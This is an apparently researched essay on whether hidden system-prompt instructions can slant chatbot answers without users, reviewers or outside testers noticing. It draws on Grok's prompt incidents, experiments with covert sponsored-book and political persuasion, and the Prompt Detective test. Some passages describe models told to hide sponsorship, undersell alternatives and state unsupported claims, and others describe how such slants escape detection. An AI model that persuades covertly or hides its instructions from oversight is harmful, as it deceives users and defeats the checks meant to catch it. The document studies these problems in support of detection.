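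Users also can't always see the system prompt. That July, Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* relayed a report that xAI's most expensive version of Grok would not show its instructions, although the regular version showed them freely.

### An instruction that named no one

The instruction xAI added in July 2025 was much more general. For controversial questions that needed a search, it told Grok to find sources representing all sides and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It mentioned no person, outlet or party. xAI published the instruction, so nobody had to trick Grok into revealing it, and Czopek notes that The Verge was reporting on it by July 7.

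People could find this instruction more easily than the February one, but they had more trouble saying what was wrong with it. Opinion columns are subjective by definition, and a careful editor would ask for all sides. But the instruction warned only about the media, not about think tanks, companies or posts on X. Musk had been complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and had objected to its use of Rolling Stone and Media Matters. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains what AI can do, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new prompt was more aggressive than May's warning against deferring to the media.

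The answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" fits the critics' reading. It relied on the Heritage Foundation, which, as a think tank, arguably fell outside the warning about the media. But one answer isn't enough to show that the instruction caused Grok to rely on that source. The New York Times measured a shift in Grok's political answers that month, but it compared whole prompts, and the one with the media instruction also invited politically incorrect claims. Nobody has published a test of the media instruction alone.

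xAI's responses to the two instructions were different as well. It withdrew the February line at once and disowned it. The July instruction was still in Grok 4's prompt on July 11, after the MechaHitler scandal, and The Decoder reports that xAI told Grok the same day to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". A company can defend a general rule about sources in public, which gives it less reason to hide the rule or to back down.

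### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's posts seemed at first to come from another such instruction. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing the behavior on the first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject and the comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw Grok look for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

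The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) adds that the model also searched for Musk's opinions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. It did not search for his opinion on the best type of mango.

Willison thought a hidden instruction was unlikely because Grok readily recited its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, so its reasoning often led it to check Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. Grok's response to a slightly reworded question supports this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments from both sides, despite being told to answer in a single word.

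xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. The model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then looked for what Musk or the company had said so that it could align itself with them. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, and said that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

If this account is right, a model can develop a sourcing bias in its owner's favor without anyone instructing it to. Noticing the bias also depended heavily on the visible reasoning, because a user who saw only the word "Israel" would have had no reason to think of Musk.

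One of the repairs shows the opposite risk, that an innocent instruction can look slanted. When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. To stop Grok from calling itself Hitler, xAI added a rule, quoted by Willison (2025), that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behavior or preferences. But a reviewer who didn't know this history would see a company telling its chatbot to disregard what others write about its product, an instruction similar to the February line. The rule might also make Grok ignore accurate news reports about its failures.

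### Whether readers check the links

Readers seldom follow citations. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above its results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary, and were more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary. The study was observational, and it counted at most three cited links per summary, so the 1% may be slightly low.

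Even people whose task is to judge an answer often don't check its references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a study in which 12 undergraduates evaluated the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but their hover rate was only about 22% and their click rate about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for some systems with poor references. The sample is very small, but these students had more reason to check than most users do.

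Links can reassure people who never open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment in which some of 4,927 Americans saw AI answers with references and others saw the same answers without them. References raised trust, and did so just as much when the links were broken or invented. The effect was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration or taxes, where people may already have firm views.

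Users also don't seem to reward better sourcing. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 65,000 answers from a site where people compare AI search systems, and found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news outlets significantly affected users' satisfaction. An insider who changed the mix of outlets might therefore cause no drop in the ratings that companies watch.

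Checking sources more diligently would help readers less than one might expect. By clicking a link, they can discover an invented source or a claim that the page doesn't support, but not that the pages were chosen selectively.

### Whether selection changes minds

There is little evidence on deliberate sourcing bias. None of these experiments gave a chatbot a hidden rule about sources and then measured what its readers came to believe. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, testing selection from a fixed set of sources.

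The researchers made mock search pages on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. They told GPT-4o to summarize the results in 100 words, emphasizing only the benefits or only the harms, and to add nothing new. Then 2,004 Americans saw a page with one of these summaries or no summary.

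On a six-point scale, summaries of the benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable than no summary did, and summaries of the harms made them 0.40 points less favorable. The two groups differed by almost 0.8 points even though they saw the same 12 results. The harm summaries also reduced people's intention to use the product, while the benefit summaries had no clear effect on it. Participants trusted both kinds of summary about equally.

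That last result doesn't show that the slant went unnoticed, because no participant saw a balanced summary for comparison. Some of the material was also factually wrong, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of selecting among true statements. Participants answered right after a single viewing, and they couldn't click the links. Experiments in which people talk with a slanted chatbot are closer to ordinary use, but they mostly slant the argument rather than the sources.

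The experiment probably understates the effect in one respect. The results that the summary left out were on the same page, so participants could read them. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question may never see those results.

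## Do users notice a slant?

The people who read slanted summaries about raw milk and fluoridation could not question them. Chatbot users can ask for other options or object to an answer, and each reply gives them another chance to notice a slant. In several experiments, people have talked or written with models secretly instructed to favor one side. Few participants noticed when the subject was books, but about half did when it was politics.

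### A bookshop with secret favorites

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page. The others told a chatbot what they liked, and it showed them five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2.

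The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these books were no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing without influence would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A rate well above 20% therefore has to come from the promotion.

The experiment compared five groups. The first used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The second used a chatbot that also listed them first and gave every book its ordinary catalog description. In the third group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to take the sponsored book, with no limit on how forcefully, and to hide the sponsorship. The fourth group's chatbot did the same, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the books. In the fifth, the chatbot had to persuade people without their noticing the attempt.

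| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, unrestrained persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The system prompt contained all of these instructions, so the experiment tests the method an insider would use. The five models did not differ significantly within any group, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one company's training. However, the system prompt also told the models that they were in an experiment, and some might be less willing to deceive people outside one.

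The last column needs some explanation, because the paper's summary relies on it. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favored. A participant's detection accuracy is the share of those picks that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. For a whole group, this works out to roughly

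detection accuracy = share who reported bias × share of their picks that were sponsored

With unrestrained persuasion, the score is 22.3% × 80.1%, or 17.9%. Scores were low almost entirely because people noticed nothing, not because they suspected the wrong books. Even with concealed persuasion, 68% of the books that suspicious participants named were sponsored, so most people who noticed something had a good idea of what it was.

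The question about bias probably didn't capture everything people noticed. Everyone in the labeled group had read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and the labels stayed on the screen throughout, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may not have thought of a labeled advertisement as bias. If so, the 14.6% who reported bias in the concealed group could also leave out people who found the chatbot a little pushy but didn't think of that as bias. On the other hand, the researchers asked everyone directly about bias, which a customer in a real shop might never consider.

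The participants were also satisfied, rating their experience on a five-point scale at 4.2 with the unrestrained chatbot and 4.1 with the concealed one, compared with 3.8 for the search page. A company that tracked only these scores would not have detected a problem. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book, about 38% of each of these persuasion groups kept the book, which was not significantly different from the other groups.

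After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they repeated the offer. The share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by an insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. A few people minded once they knew, but most of those who had kept the book still wanted it.

### The price of concealment

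Hiding the intent to persuade made the instruction much less effective. Compared with the search page, unrestrained persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points, while concealed persuasion raised it by 18.3, about half as much. Compared with the neutral chatbot, which is the fairer comparison because only the instruction differs, concealment reduced the gain by about 60%.

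The concealed chatbot led nearly twice as many people to the sponsored book as the search page did, and the number who reported bias was not significantly higher. This is a counterexample to the strong claim that no prompt can have a large effect on people without arousing suspicion. The weaker claim that a prompt has less influence when it must go unnoticed holds up well, because avoiding attention removed much of the chatbot's influence.

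It is less clear that concealment produced more sponsored choices for each person who noticed bias. Compared with the neutral chatbot, unrestrained persuasion produced about 2.9 extra sponsored choices for every extra person who reported bias, and concealed persuasion produced about 3.5. The concealed chatbot may therefore have aroused less suspicion mainly because it persuaded less. But the extra suspicion in the concealed group could be due to chance, so the true ratio could be much higher than 3.5. The gap is also wider when the search page is the baseline, with ratios of 3.7 for unrestrained persuasion and 6.1 for concealed persuasion.

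The models' book descriptions give some support to this reading. Salvi and colleagues sorted the sales techniques in them into 11 types and counted how often each appeared for sponsored and other books. When told to hide their intent, the models used mostly the same techniques, but less. For example, they tied sponsored books to the customer's own tastes more often than other books, by 65 percentage points without concealment and 33 points with it. Differences in technique and wording accounted statistically for over 90% of the gap in sales between the two groups.

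The experiment tested only one concealed instruction, and a different one might lose more or less of the effect. The concealed group was also recruited separately and took part about two weeks after the unrestrained group, so the comparison between them is not strictly randomized. The sponsored books were chosen at random. Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser could promote books that suit the customer, which would probably work better and presumably look more natural.

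The stakes were also low, since few people worry much about which of five well-reviewed novels they end up with. Someone choosing a pension or a surgeon has more reason to check. The researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere.

### Underselling the alternatives

Discouraging customers from the other books was the technique that best predicted whether they would choose the sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues call this "active hedging", meaning caveats and warnings that dampen interest in a book. Customers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about every other book and never about the sponsored one than when there was no such difference. Flat, perfunctory descriptions of the other books came next, at 19 points, followed by linking the sponsored book to the customer's tastes, at 12.

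Lavish praise had no significant association with people's choices, but it may still have influenced them. The unrestrained models praised nearly every sponsored book and almost none of the others, which left hardly any conversations without praise for comparison. The other results are also only correlations, because the models decided when to hedge and may have done so more with customers who were already leaning toward the sponsored book.

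If underselling does work, it helps explain why so few people noticed the slant. Customers recognize a sales pitch when a chatbot calls a thriller "unputdownable", but a remark that another thriller starts slowly sounds candid. Because they see only one description of each book, they can't know that the chatbot would have left that remark out if the slow-starting book had been the sponsored one.

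Some of the slant went beyond honest selection, however. The unrestrained models often stated claims about a sponsored book's reputation as fact without any support in the catalog, 43 percentage points more often than for other books. Claims that the catalog contradicted were rare, and their rates for sponsored and other books differed by three points. So a customer who checked facts could have caught some of the slant, but probably not most of it.

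### What a complaint is worth

Some people suspect bias in any system. About 11% of participants reported bias in the two groups where the only promotion was the order of the books. Those who had used the search page were mostly guessing, because only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, and random picks would give 20%. Users of the neutral chatbot did a little better, at 38%, so a few of them may have noticed that sponsored books came first.

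Complaints of bias are hard to interpret because some users report it even when the chatbot has a neutral instruction. Suppose that a chatbot is equally likely to be running the concealed instruction or the neutral one, and that a user reports bias. Since 14.6% of users report bias under the concealed instruction and 10.7% under the neutral one, the chance that the chatbot is running the concealed instruction rises from 50% to about 58%. With unrestrained persuasion, it would rise to about 68%. Neither figure would justify much confidence that the user is right.

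In principle, a large number of users could do better. If the increase from 10.7% to 14.6% is real, a company that asked the same question of about 1,100 users before a change and 1,100 after it would have an 80% chance of detecting it. But the experiment was too small to show that it is real. After adjusting for multiple comparisons, the effect of the concealed instruction could be anywhere from a decrease of about two percentage points to an increase of ten. People outside the company have no such survey. They see only the users who complain in public and don't know how many others had the same experience but said nothing.

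The content of users' complaints may be more informative than their number. In the experiment, the software chose different sponsored books for different people, so their suspicions could not converge on one title. A real sponsor would want the same product promoted in every conversation, and a political manipulator would want the same candidate or cause promoted. If suspicious users name the right product about two-thirds of the time, their complaints will keep mentioning it, while complaints about an honest chatbot will be scattered. The book experiment therefore probably understates what users could discover by talking to one another.

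### Political slant is easier to spot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had already tested a slant that was the same for everyone who used a given version of the model. They assigned each of 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model. The participants did not know that the model might be biased. The researchers put a hidden instruction before each participant's message instead of in a system prompt. It told the model which side to take and included some measures to keep this from being obvious.

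Each participant discussed two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They also played a mayor dividing a city's leftover money among public safety, schools, welfare and services for veterans, once before getting the model's advice and once after. Democrats who talked with the conservative model moved 5.7% of the budget away from schools on average, and gave veterans 5.5% more. Republicans who talked with the liberal model took 6.6% from public safety and gave schools 5.0% more. Opinions on the obscure topics also moved toward the model's side in most comparisons, including among people from the opposing party.

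At the end, participants said whether they thought the models had been biased in any way. Of those with a slanted model, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", the same share for both parties.

Fisher and colleagues treat this rate as worryingly low, but the baseline for comparison is the neutral model, not a coin toss. The paper's tables imply that about 17 of the 111 people with the neutral model, or 15%, also called it biased, so the slant raised the rate from 15% to 54%. By the same calculation as before, a complaint about one of these models would raise the probability that it was slanted from 50% to about 78%. This is good evidence that users can see a slant in ordinary conversation, since about half of the people with a slanted model did so without warning after three short conversations.

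Several things could explain why they noticed the slant so much more often than the book buyers did. Americans know what the two parties stand for, so a model that always favors the police over schools fits a pattern they recognize. People have no comparable sense of which novels a chatbot should recommend. The participants also had three chances to see the same lean, and the model was told to be an extreme partisan, far from Phillips's 3 percent. The answer option "likely yes" might have encouraged people to report a hunch, but this can't explain much of the difference, because people with an unslanted model reported bias at similar rates in the two experiments.

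The conversations were less blatant than the instruction might suggest. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the slanted models and the neutral one, though the result was close to the threshold for significance. The models clearly differed in framing, with the conservative one talking more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. People who expect subtle manipulation worry most about framing, and in this experiment it changed participants' decisions and half of the participants noticed it.

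*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a later study of manipulative chatbot behavior, supports this. Its participants responded to scenarios that each contained one such behavior. Many doubted the neutrality of a politically slanted answer about an election, and one called it manipulation. Participants also overwhelmingly recognized a chatbot's unsolicited recommendations of Amazon products as advertising. Unlike a bookshop user, who asks for a book and expects to hear about books, someone who asks how to sleep better and gets a list of products can see that the answer has strayed from the question.

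Whether people see a political slant may also depend on whether they share it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which participants often called a flattering model "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their views. A slanted chatbot might then seem neutral to everyone who agrees with it. Complaints would come mainly from the other side, and people who like the answers could dismiss those complaints as partisan.

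### Noticing without resisting

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who recognized the bias moved toward the model's position about as much as people who did not. The experiment was not designed to test whether recognizing bias protects people from it, and only about 50 people in each party recognized a slant, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect. Weak evidence suggested that people who said they knew more about AI than most were harder to sway.

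Research on slanted autocomplete provides a better test because the researchers decided who got a warning. It began with an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, then a doctoral student at Cornell University. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

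Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words that favored testing, which they could accept with the tab key. Their opinions ended up almost half a point more favorable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Even the opinions of the 30% or so who never accepted a suggestion shifted.

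Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and this had less effect. The arguments were apparently more persuasive as suggestions during writing, so the results may not fully apply to a chatbot that answers questions.

Few participants thought anything was wrong. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Some may have agreed with that phrase because they found the suggestions reasonable, even if they hadn't judged them balanced. But most participants also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them, which is harder to explain by the wording.

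In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and others right afterward. Neither message reduced the shift in opinions. Mor Naaman, the Cornell professor who led the work, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, since similar ones have had some success against misinformation, and now wonders whether warnings need to appear next to each suggestion.

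The bookshop's labels appeared next to each sponsored book, but they didn't help much either. They lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But a sponsorship label contains no counterargument, and a reader may reasonably decide that a sponsored novel still sounds good. Political warnings might work better if they included what the assistant was leaving out.

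There is only weak evidence that people who notice a chatbot's slant discount what it tells them, although those who hope users will see through the slant usually assume this. Noticing still matters because a person who has noticed can tell someone else.

### Millions of users comparing notes

In all of these experiments, participants worked alone, and most used the system only once. People who think manipulation is conspicuous can fairly object that real chatbots have millions of users who talk to each other. Even if 99% of them missed a manipulation, tens of thousands could still notice it, and one persuasive post might be enough to alert the rest.

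Unlike the participants, regular users also remember how the chatbot used to behave. People noticed the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 in their private conversations within days because the assistant they used every day had changed its manner. Grok's users had a similar advantage in February 2025, when it stopped giving its well-known answer about who spreads misinformation. A sudden change to something people often ask about is therefore much more likely to be discovered than the bookshop figures suggest. But someone asking about a local ballot measure for the first time has no earlier answer to compare with the new one.

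A user who notices a slant can convince others more easily if the answer is obviously odd. Grok's remarks about white genocide in reply to a question about baseball were plainly out of place. A screenshot of a chatbot recommending a decent novel, or mentioning crime before schools in its advice on a city budget, proves nothing by itself. The user would have to show that the chatbot does this consistently and that it would answer differently without the instruction. Other users can ask the same question, but their answers will vary by chance and may also depend on what the chatbot has stored about each of them.

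Grok's replies were also public, whereas other people see a private chatbot's replies only when a user thinks they are worth posting. Readers can't be sure that a screenshot is genuine, or that the user hadn't asked for a biased answer earlier in the conversation. Someone who suspects a pattern has to ask strangers for their chats, and most of those who respond will already be suspicious.

The slant that Fisher and colleagues tested would probably have been discovered even if every conversation were private. If more than half of a chatbot's users thought it was partisan, and far fewer had thought so a month earlier, the change would be hard to miss. Discovery is much less certain for an instruction like the one in the bookshop. If a million customers were asked, about 146,000 would say they had noticed bias, but about 107,000 would say the same of the neutral chatbot. The additional 39,000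 would have no way of knowing that the instruction had caused the bias they noticed.

A slant too small for users to agree on can still have consequences. Naaman told Science News that changing the outcome of an election might take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That remark concerns how close elections can be, and none of these experiments measured votes. Dolan notes that the autocomplete studies tested only short-term effects, so the shift may have faded within weeks or grown with repeated use. Salvi and colleagues are also unsure whether repeat customers would become more trusting or more suspicious.

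Grok's changes in July 2025 give some idea of which slants users notice. Users complained within two days that Grok had tilted to the right, but only the Times's replay showed that many of its answers on social issues had moved left.

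## What reviewers and outside testers can find

The Times reporters could measure what users had missed because they had Grok's old prompts and could ask the same questions under each one. Most people who might catch a manipulation have less information. A colleague reviewing a prompt edit may not know how it will change the model's answers, and an outside tester can study the answers but can't see the prompt.

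### Reading the text

System prompts are written in ordinary language, so a colleague can object to one without technical tools. Anyone at xAI who read the February 2025 line protecting Musk and Trump could have seen the problem. Reviewers usually see only the lines that changed, so they don't have to find one new sentence among thousands of words.

The Grok incidents are poor evidence of how well review works, because nobody seems to have reviewed the February and May edits, and xAI blamed the July outburst on a software update. After the May incident, xAI added checks to its review process, but the news item *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* notes that the company did not say what they were. An owner can also overrule a reviewer, although at least one more person then knows about the instruction.

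A reviewer who reads the edit can still misjudge a rule that sounds fair. Suppose a housing charity tells its chatbot to base answers about rental disputes on court records. A colleague would probably approve, since court records are more reliable than anecdotes. But if landlords bring most of the cases, the records will mostly describe tenants who stopped paying rent, and seldom landlords who left the heating broken. Nobody intended the resulting slant, and the rule's wording doesn't reveal it. xAI's July 2025 warning about biased media posed the same difficulty for a much larger audience.

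The reviewer can find out by running the old and new prompts on the same questions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) shows one way to measure the result. It uses the system prompt to give models various personas, has them answer a political questionnaire, and records how far the answers move, how widely they scatter and whether they move more easily in one direction. The paper uses the questionnaire only to detect movement, not to establish a model's true politics. Because the models' responses were constrained, this method could miss an edit that changed the emphasis of an ordinary answer but not its conclusion.

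Someone inside the company could run a better test than this. They know what the edit says, so they can write questions about its subject and related subjects, and switch prompts while keeping the model the same. An outside tester has to guess the subject and can't be sure the model hasn't changed.

### What publishing the prompts has allowed

When xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, the public could review them too. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* called this a first for a leading AI company, though Anthropic had published the prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's regular assessment of AI companies, lists what xAI's GitHub page held that November: prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot that replies on X and a feature that explains posts,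 as well as text that xAI adds to programmers' requests.

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders examine them. Journalists reported on the instruction about media bias within a day of its appearance. The Times could replay Grok's old prompts, and Kröger and Barkett could test their detection method on a prompt from a real product.

The July outburst also exposed a weakness in how xAI published its prompts. Willison searched the history of the published prompts for one of the lines that xAI had blamed, about not being afraid to offend people, and did not find it. xAI was updating the page by hand, so someone could read every published version carefully and still miss the text causing the trouble. Willison recommended that xAI make the page update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

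xAI doesn't seem to have kept the page up to date. In September 2026, the GitHub account of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the last change to the Grok prompts, although several of its other projects had changed in the previous few weeks. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) had reported a new model that August. The published prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4 opened by telling the model which version it was, so Grok 4.6 presumably runs on a prompt that the public has not seen. The company did release the prompts of Grok Build, its programming agent, with the rest of that program's code in July 2026, Willison reports. But people are much less likely to ask a programming agent about an election.

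Observers disagree about whether xAI still publishes its prompts. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credited only xAI and Anthropic, among nine companies, with publishing their prompts. It described xAI's releases as regular but dated the last one to December 2025. By late April, Willison was already calling Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. He had used Claude to turn Anthropic's page into dated files, so anyone can see which lines changed from one model to the next.

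A company could also publish one prompt and run another. AI Futures Project considered this objection and thought ordinary corporate law would mostly deter such deception. Regulators, investors and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence, so a company willing to keep its prompt secret may not dare to publish a false one. If an employee revealed the real instructions, the company could face charges of securities fraud. AI Futures Project would let companies black out dangerous passages, such as a list of bomb-making techniques, if they explained why. The legal argument is a reasonable answer to deliberate fraud by a large company, but the missing line of July 2025 may not have involved a lie. Someone may have forgotten to update the page, which would mislead readers just as much.

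Regulators may see prompts that the public can't. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, has companies include the system prompt in their model reports, and xAI has signed the relevant chapter. However, a report written when a model is released would not contain a line that someone added months later.

### Comparing answers before and after

An outside tester who can't rely on the system prompt's text has to work from the chatbot's answers. Kröger and Barkett adapted Prompt Detective, a test that Levin and colleagues published in 2025 to help companies find out whether someone else was using their system prompt without permission. The test compares two sets of answers and estimates whether the same prompt produced both. Kröger and Barkett applied it to one chatbot at two different times.

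The test has five steps:

1. Choose some questions, ask the chatbot each one several times and save the answers as a baseline.
2. Later, ask the same questions the same number of times.
3. Turn each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An embedding model does this, and it gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
4. Average the earlier vectors, average the later ones, and calculate how similar the two averages are.
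5. For each question, mix the earlier and later answers together, deal them at random into two new groups, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

The measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. For two average vectors a and b, it is

s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Some divergence is normal, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. Step 5 measures how much to expect. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which answers came first, so the real division into earlier and later answers should look like any random one. The p-value is the share of random divisions whose similarity is as low as the real one, or lower. Kröger and Barkett reported a change whenever it was below 5%. Dealing out the answers separately for each question keeps the mix of questions the same in both groups.

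In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tester asks a chatbot four times in March and four times in April whether a town should build a bypass. The vectors representing the answers have only two numbers each, while real ones have hundreds.

| | 1st answer | 2nd answer | 3rd answer | 4th answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | (7, 3) | (6, 4) | (8, 2) | (7, 3) | (7, 3) |
| April | (5, 5) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) | (3, 7) | (4, 6) |

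The similarity of the two averages is

s = (7 × 4 + 3 × 6) / (√58 × √52) = 46 / 54.9 ≈ 0.84

There are 70 ways to split eight answers into a first and a second group of four. Most of them mix March with April and give averages that are closer together. For example, if one group has (8, 2), (6, 4) and the two copies of (4, 6), both averages are (5.5, 4.5) and the similarity is 1. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a similarity as low as 0.84. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%, and the test reports a change. With more answers there are too many splits to try them all, so the program uses a random sample of them.

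The test doesn't reveal what changed. The April answers might be more hostile to the bypass, or they might just be shorter.

### How well the test worked

Kröger and Barkett simulated manipulation by slanting a system prompt. In the first experiment, an addition to the prompt gave the model one of 20 religious or secular outlooks, from Catholic to atheist. In the second, the addition made the model sympathetic to one of 20 political controversies, most of them conspiracy theories. In the third, they rewrote parts of Grok 4's published prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview. Each experiment used five open questions, such as what role religious leaders should play in a crisis. In some comparisons the prompt stayed the same, so any detection would be a false alarm.

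| Experiment | Model | Edits caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
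| Grok 4's prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

The most striking result was for conspiracy theories, where the test caught 185 of 186 edits even though the prompts told the model not to state its belief openly. None of the five questions mentioned a conspiracy theory; they were about subjects like economic inequality and what schools should teach.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the religious prompts also asked for concealment. According to one sentence, they instructed the model to obscure its religious perspective. But none of the 20 templates in the appendix does so, and the paper presents concealment as a way the conspiracy experiment differed from the religious one. The sentence is almost certainly missing the word "not". The religious results therefore show that the test can detect an open slant, and only the conspiracy results are evidence about a hidden one.

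A separate example in the appendix shows what a concealed slant can look like. A model with a neutral prompt answered a question about abortion policy by listing points of agreement and dispute. With a prompt that gave it the persona of a conservative Christian who never mentions faith, it wrote about protecting the vulnerable, adoption and support for families. The second answer clearly takes a side, but a reader who saw only that answer might assume it was the chatbot's usual view.

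These results are less impressive than the percentages suggest, because the unslanted prompts hadn't been edited at all. The experiments therefore show that the test can distinguish an edited prompt from an unedited one, but not that it can distinguish a slanted edit from a harmless one. The original prompts in the first two experiments were also only one sentence long, so any addition made up a large part of the edited prompt. Several of the conspiracy additions also asked for a delicate or refined tone, and the test may have detected the tone more than the belief. That could explain why it caught the concealed slants slightly more often than the open ones.

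The Grok experiment used a long, realistic prompt, but it tested only one edit, repeated 37 times. The edit added one instruction, rewrote four others, and told the model to favor traditional values whatever the question. An instruction about a single local election would not affect answers to any of the five questions, so the test would almost always miss it. Kröger and Barkett also did not vary the strength of the slant, so their results don't show whether the test could detect something like Phillips's 3 percent.

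### Why an alarm is not proof of a slant

The test needs a baseline of answers collected before the edit. A tester who starts collecting answers in June can't detect an edit made in May. If the model has also been replaced, comparing its answers with the old baseline can show that the product changed, but not that anyone edited the prompt, because a new model would answer differently even with the same prompt.

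Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that the test is too sensitive in one respect. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. Companies often edit their prompts for ordinary reasons, so many alarms would be correct but unimportant, and someone would have to investigate each one.

Published prompts would make this much easier. If the alarm follows a published edit, the tester can read the edit and replay both versions. If the published prompt has not changed, the tester has reason to ask the company what else changed. Testers could also use Prompt Detective to check whether a company is using the prompt it published, which is close to the tool's original purpose. They would run the published prompt through the company's API and compare the answers with those from the app. A mismatch would not prove dishonesty, because the answers could also differ due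 to search tools, stored facts about the user or text that the company adds to API requests.

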